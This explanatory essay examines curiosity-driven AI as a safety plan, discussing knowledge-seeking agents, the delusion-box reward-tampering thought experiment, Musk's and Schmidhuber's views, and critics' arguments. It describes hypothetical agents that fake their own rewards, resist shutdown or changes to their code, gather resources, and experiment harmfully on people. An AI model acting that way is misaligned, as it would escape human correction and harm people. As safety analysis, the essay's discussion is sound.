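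*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and investigate only when the expected benefit justifies the effort. Suppose a delivery robot notices a door it has never opened. Looking behind it takes one minute, and there is a 3% chance of finding a shortcut that would save 100 minutes over the coming month. Looking would therefore save 3 minutes on average, more than the minute it takes, so the robot opens the door. On its last day of work, a shortcut would save almost nothing, so the robot would walk past. A robot with a large enough novelty bonus would open the door on either day.

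Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely investigate things in this calculating way, and that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace the drive with the calculation. This is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments, in which an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to start valuing happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that valued novelty for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it. Replacing the drive makes sense only if the AI treats curiosity as a means to something else.

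A reader of Soares's post made a different objection, that an agent has to become intelligent before it can do such calculations, and a curiosity drive may be how it gets there. The agents that did well on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for Soares's view, since they explored by testing theories, with no reported novelty reward. But their models had also learned from a great deal of text written by curious people.

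Even an AI trained on a curiosity reward may not end up with curiosity as its goal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Pathak and colleagues found that curiosity training in one Mario level helped their agent in another. The agent may have learned to look for unfamiliar scenes, but it could just as well have learned to run right and jump over things, because Mario's unfamiliar scenes are on the right. Testing which it had learned would require a level with the new scenes on the left.

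The gap is smaller for agents that plan. Sancaktar and colleagues' simulated arm searches for actions that will earn its curiosity reward, so it does pursue that reward, at least as far ahead as it plans. A language model trained with a curiosity bonus has no built-in search of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as a failed attempt at truth-seeking. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The episode shows an instruction misfiring, but it is weak evidence about curiosity rewards, which work through training rather than through instructions.

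### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists can avoid the training problem by studying ideal agents whose goals they define. The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational reinforcement learner, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could generate, gives simpler ones more initial weight, discards those that its observations contradict, and plans for the highest expected reward. A knowledge-seeking agent works the same way, except that a measure of how much it has learned replaces the reward.

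Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use the measure

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\rho(h)$ is the total initial weight of the environments still consistent with it. Suppose the agent starts with eight equally likely deterministic environments. An experiment that rules out four of them raises its utility from −1 to −0.5, and when only one is left its utility is −0.125. The agent counts only the utility it will have a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can put up with a dull stretch that leads to a decisive experiment.

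This measure goes wrong when the world contains noise. Each burst of static is improbable, so $\rho(h)$ keeps falling even though the agent learns nothing. Orseau admits in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in agents that maximise the entropy of their observations.

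Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solve this by rewarding the change in the agent's beliefs. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of such agents, defines the reward through the entropy $H$ of the belief $w$ about which environment the agent is in:

$$u_t = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$$

(The website's formula has the terms in the opposite order, which would reward the agent for becoming less certain.) On average, the reward is the information gain from the section on planning, taken over every computable environment. Static doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

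Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. The last property could spare people some harm, because an agent that can work out from chemistry what a poison does has less reason to feed it to anyone. The result about traps is less reassuring, because it protects the agent's opportunities to learn, and a world without people wouldn't count as a trap if it left plenty to study.

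### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau ask what different agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the agent would otherwise have seen of the world, $d_t$ is a program the agent writes, and $o_t$ is what the agent sees. A robot that can hang a screen in front of its own camera has a crude version of this setup.

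A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $1 - P(1-\bar r)$, even if the agent assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

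$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, it needs to be about 67% sure. An agent that tries to predict correctly also uses the box, programming it to show something easy to predict.

A knowledge seeker has much less to gain from a delusion box. If four of the eight environments contain one, the agent can try the box and learn that it is in one of those four, which brings its utility to −0.5. After that, the box shows only the output of the agent's own programs, which is the same in all four environments. To reach −0.125, the agent has to look at the world. Orseau explained in the interview that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows anything it would show itself.

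Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument also depends on the box being unable to generate random observations. If it can, the 2011 agent can use it to supply itself with random noise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) adds that knowledge seekers have very specialised goals, so their resistance to the box doesn't help designers who want an AI to do some other job.

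An agent rewarded for raw prediction error is much closer to the reinforcement learner, because it can program the box to show static and keep its prediction error high indefinitely. The static doesn't have to be truly random. Orseau's explanation assumes that an agent can predict what its own programs will output, but a real agent could run a pseudorandom number generator whose output its world model can't learn to predict. An agent rewarded for learning progress could instead feed itself an endless supply of easy new patterns.

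Real curious agents have another weakness because their intrinsic reward is a number in a computer. If training has led an agent to pursue that number, the agent could raise it by erasing part of its world model and relearning it. Li and colleagues did something similar when they reset their language-model agent's projector.

### Why Musk and Schmidhuber are hopeful

Musk made curiosity the core of his safety plan when he presented xAI in July 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". A later article in Fortune (2023) quotes his reason, that "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". CMSWire reports that he thought all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

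Musk's argument also rests on doubts about the alternatives. In remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he says he would pause advanced AI if he could, but doesn't consider that realistic. Anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality, and Musk fears that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite. He calls curiosity the best idea he can come up with. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 he still expected AI to be good for humanity, but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would like to be alive to see it.

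Schmidhuber similarly told The Hindu in 2017 that AIs "will be very interested in us". But on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that they would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, then lose interest once they understood it and find other AIs more interesting. In an interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he compared this with people's lack of interest in ants, and said that being smarter than ants doesn't lead people to kill them all.

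His theory of compression progress predicts this, since an agent earns no further reward from a subject it has fully compressed. On his account, the AIs' curiosity protects people at first, and later people are safe because the AIs are busy with each other.

### Being interesting is not enough

A little experimental evidence supports the premise that a curious AI would prefer people to rocks. In Kim and colleagues' virtual room, an agent rewarded for learning progress learned about the spheres with complex behaviour instead of fixating on the random ones. But that agent couldn't disturb the spheres or take them apart, and critics of Musk's plan worry that a curious AI would do this to people.

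Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. The formula for information gain has no term for the welfare of whoever supplies the information. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a chemical causes a disease. Ten years of hospital records would give it 0.5 bits, while deliberately exposing a thousand people would give it 0.9 bits within a month. If the agent values only information, it will expose the people because it learns more that way.

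Musk could answer that harm also destroys information, because people behave differently in captivity and nobody can observe a civilisation once it is gone. This gives a curious agent some reason to be careful with subjects it still has questions about. It doesn't give the agent a reason to treat them well, and it no longer applies once the agent's questions are answered.

Alexander doubts that the questions would last. Scientists have raised colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Small agents lose interest too, as when Groth and colleagues' robot arm lifted cubes less as it learned to predict the result. A reward that doesn't fade might keep an agent interested in people, but the obvious candidate, raw prediction error, also attracts the agent to random static. Learning progress and information gain avoid static because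 they fade when there is nothing left to learn. Unlike cubes, people keep producing new music, inventions and arguments, but nobody knows how quickly a superintelligence would learn to predict them.

The weakest step in Musk's argument, though, is the comparison with other planets. A powerful agent would compare humanity with everything it could make from the same matter. Suppose that in a year it could learn 1 unit from Mars as it is, 100 from human civilisation, and 1,000 from a giant laboratory built out of the Earth. Musk has argued that the agent would learn more from civilisation than from Mars, but his conclusion requires that it also learn more from civilisation than from the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't, because free and healthy humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, run simulations, and eventually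 take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

These predictions are as speculative as Musk's, since nobody has measured how much a superintelligence could learn from either option. They also assume an agent that values knowledge above everything else and has the power to rebuild a planet. An agent that also cared about people, and gave curiosity a small enough weight, would not choose the laboratory. Alexander himself thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, provided it isn't the whole safety plan.

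In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes treats even a partial curiosity reward as a possible problem, because it rewards the AI for satisfying its own curiosity, which isn't exactly what its designers want. They could reduce the curiosity reward's weight during training, as some of the methods in the first section do, but an AI that had already come to value novelty might still value it afterward.

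Schmidhuber's analogy with ants is not very reassuring either. People rarely set out to kill ants, but they do kill them when they build roads and houses. An AI that had lost interest in people could harm them in the same way if it wanted their land or electricity.

### Knowledge takes time and resources

Alexander also argues that people would keep more control over an AI that follows orders. They could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began harmful experiments. An AI with curiosity as its basic goal would have no reason to obey.

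An agent that valued novelty would also have a reason to stay switched on. If it expects to learn 10 units a day for the next 1,000 days, it would lose 10,000 units by being switched off, so preventing the shutdown is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than that. It would also learn more each day with more computers, energy and instruments. An agent with almost any ambitious goal has similar reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, which is known as instrumental convergence. Byrnes's example is an AI that only wants to invent a better solar cell. That AI might finish its job one day, whereas one that wants to know everything would always have a use for more instruments.

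Ring and Orseau found a version of this in ideal agents whose code the environment could rewrite, so that an agent could in effect die. Under simple conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent that only tries to survive, because it is guaranteed maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge seeker has to do more than survive, since survival alone doesn't teach it anything, but it also tries to prevent changes to its code because it needs that code to keep choosing good experiments.

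Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for general AI. They judge an agent by whether it behaves as designed, and the knowledge seeker does. This test doesn't show whether people would want to live alongside such an agent. An agent that resists changes to its code would also resist engineers trying to correct it.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that AIXI-like planning has a built-in drive to reduce uncertainty, and that such an agent acquires power even when this brings no immediate reward. That result also concerns ideal planners, and existing agents provide very little evidence either way. Curious agents in games avoided dying when death sent them back to familiar scenes, but they could do this without understanding that a shutdown would end their learning.

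*MISR* (2024) describes knowledge seeking as a possible component of power-seeking, and tests it in language models. In one task, a model freely explores an unfamiliar Linux system, knowing it will have to answer questions about the system afterwards. This measures how well the model gathers knowledge when asked to, but not whether it would do so on its own or would protect its ability to continue.

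A more relevant experiment seems feasible. Researchers could put a planning agent like Sancaktar and colleagues' arm in a simulation with creatures and a switch that turns the agent off. The agent could watch the creatures, disturb them or dismantle them for parts that improve its sensors. If agents with several different curiosity rewards left the creatures and the switch alone, that would give the hopeful view some support. But the result might not carry over to an agent that understood what people are, or that recognised the simulation as a test.

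### Open-ended systems and knowledge without action

Some of these problems arise even if no single agent is curious. An open-ended system keeps generating new things, such as tasks, programs or designs for other AIs, and builds on the promising ones. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask whether anyone can control such a system's creativity productively and predictably. Designers would have little need for the system if they could foresee everything it would produce. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that constant change makes it harder to keep a system aligned, predictable and under control.

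A safety check on each new product helps only if it works on things its designers didn't anticipate. Suppose a system invents practice tasks for household robots, and a filter trained on kitchen accidents removes the dangerous ones. If the system favours novelty, it will move on from kitchens to garages, where the filter may miss a dangerous task involving a car jack because its training data included none. The delivery robot's hard limit in the previous section had the same weakness.

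*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would pursue knowledge by explaining the world from observations instead of acting in it. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly. If the design worked as intended, the system would run no experiments on people and have no goal that a shutdown could interfere with.

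The drawback is that, unlike a curious agent, the system couldn't choose where its next data came from. People would have to decide where to look, perhaps with its advice. If they asked it to rank experiments by information gain alone, it would rank deliberately exposing a thousand people above studying ten years of hospital records, and they would have to reject that experiment themselves.
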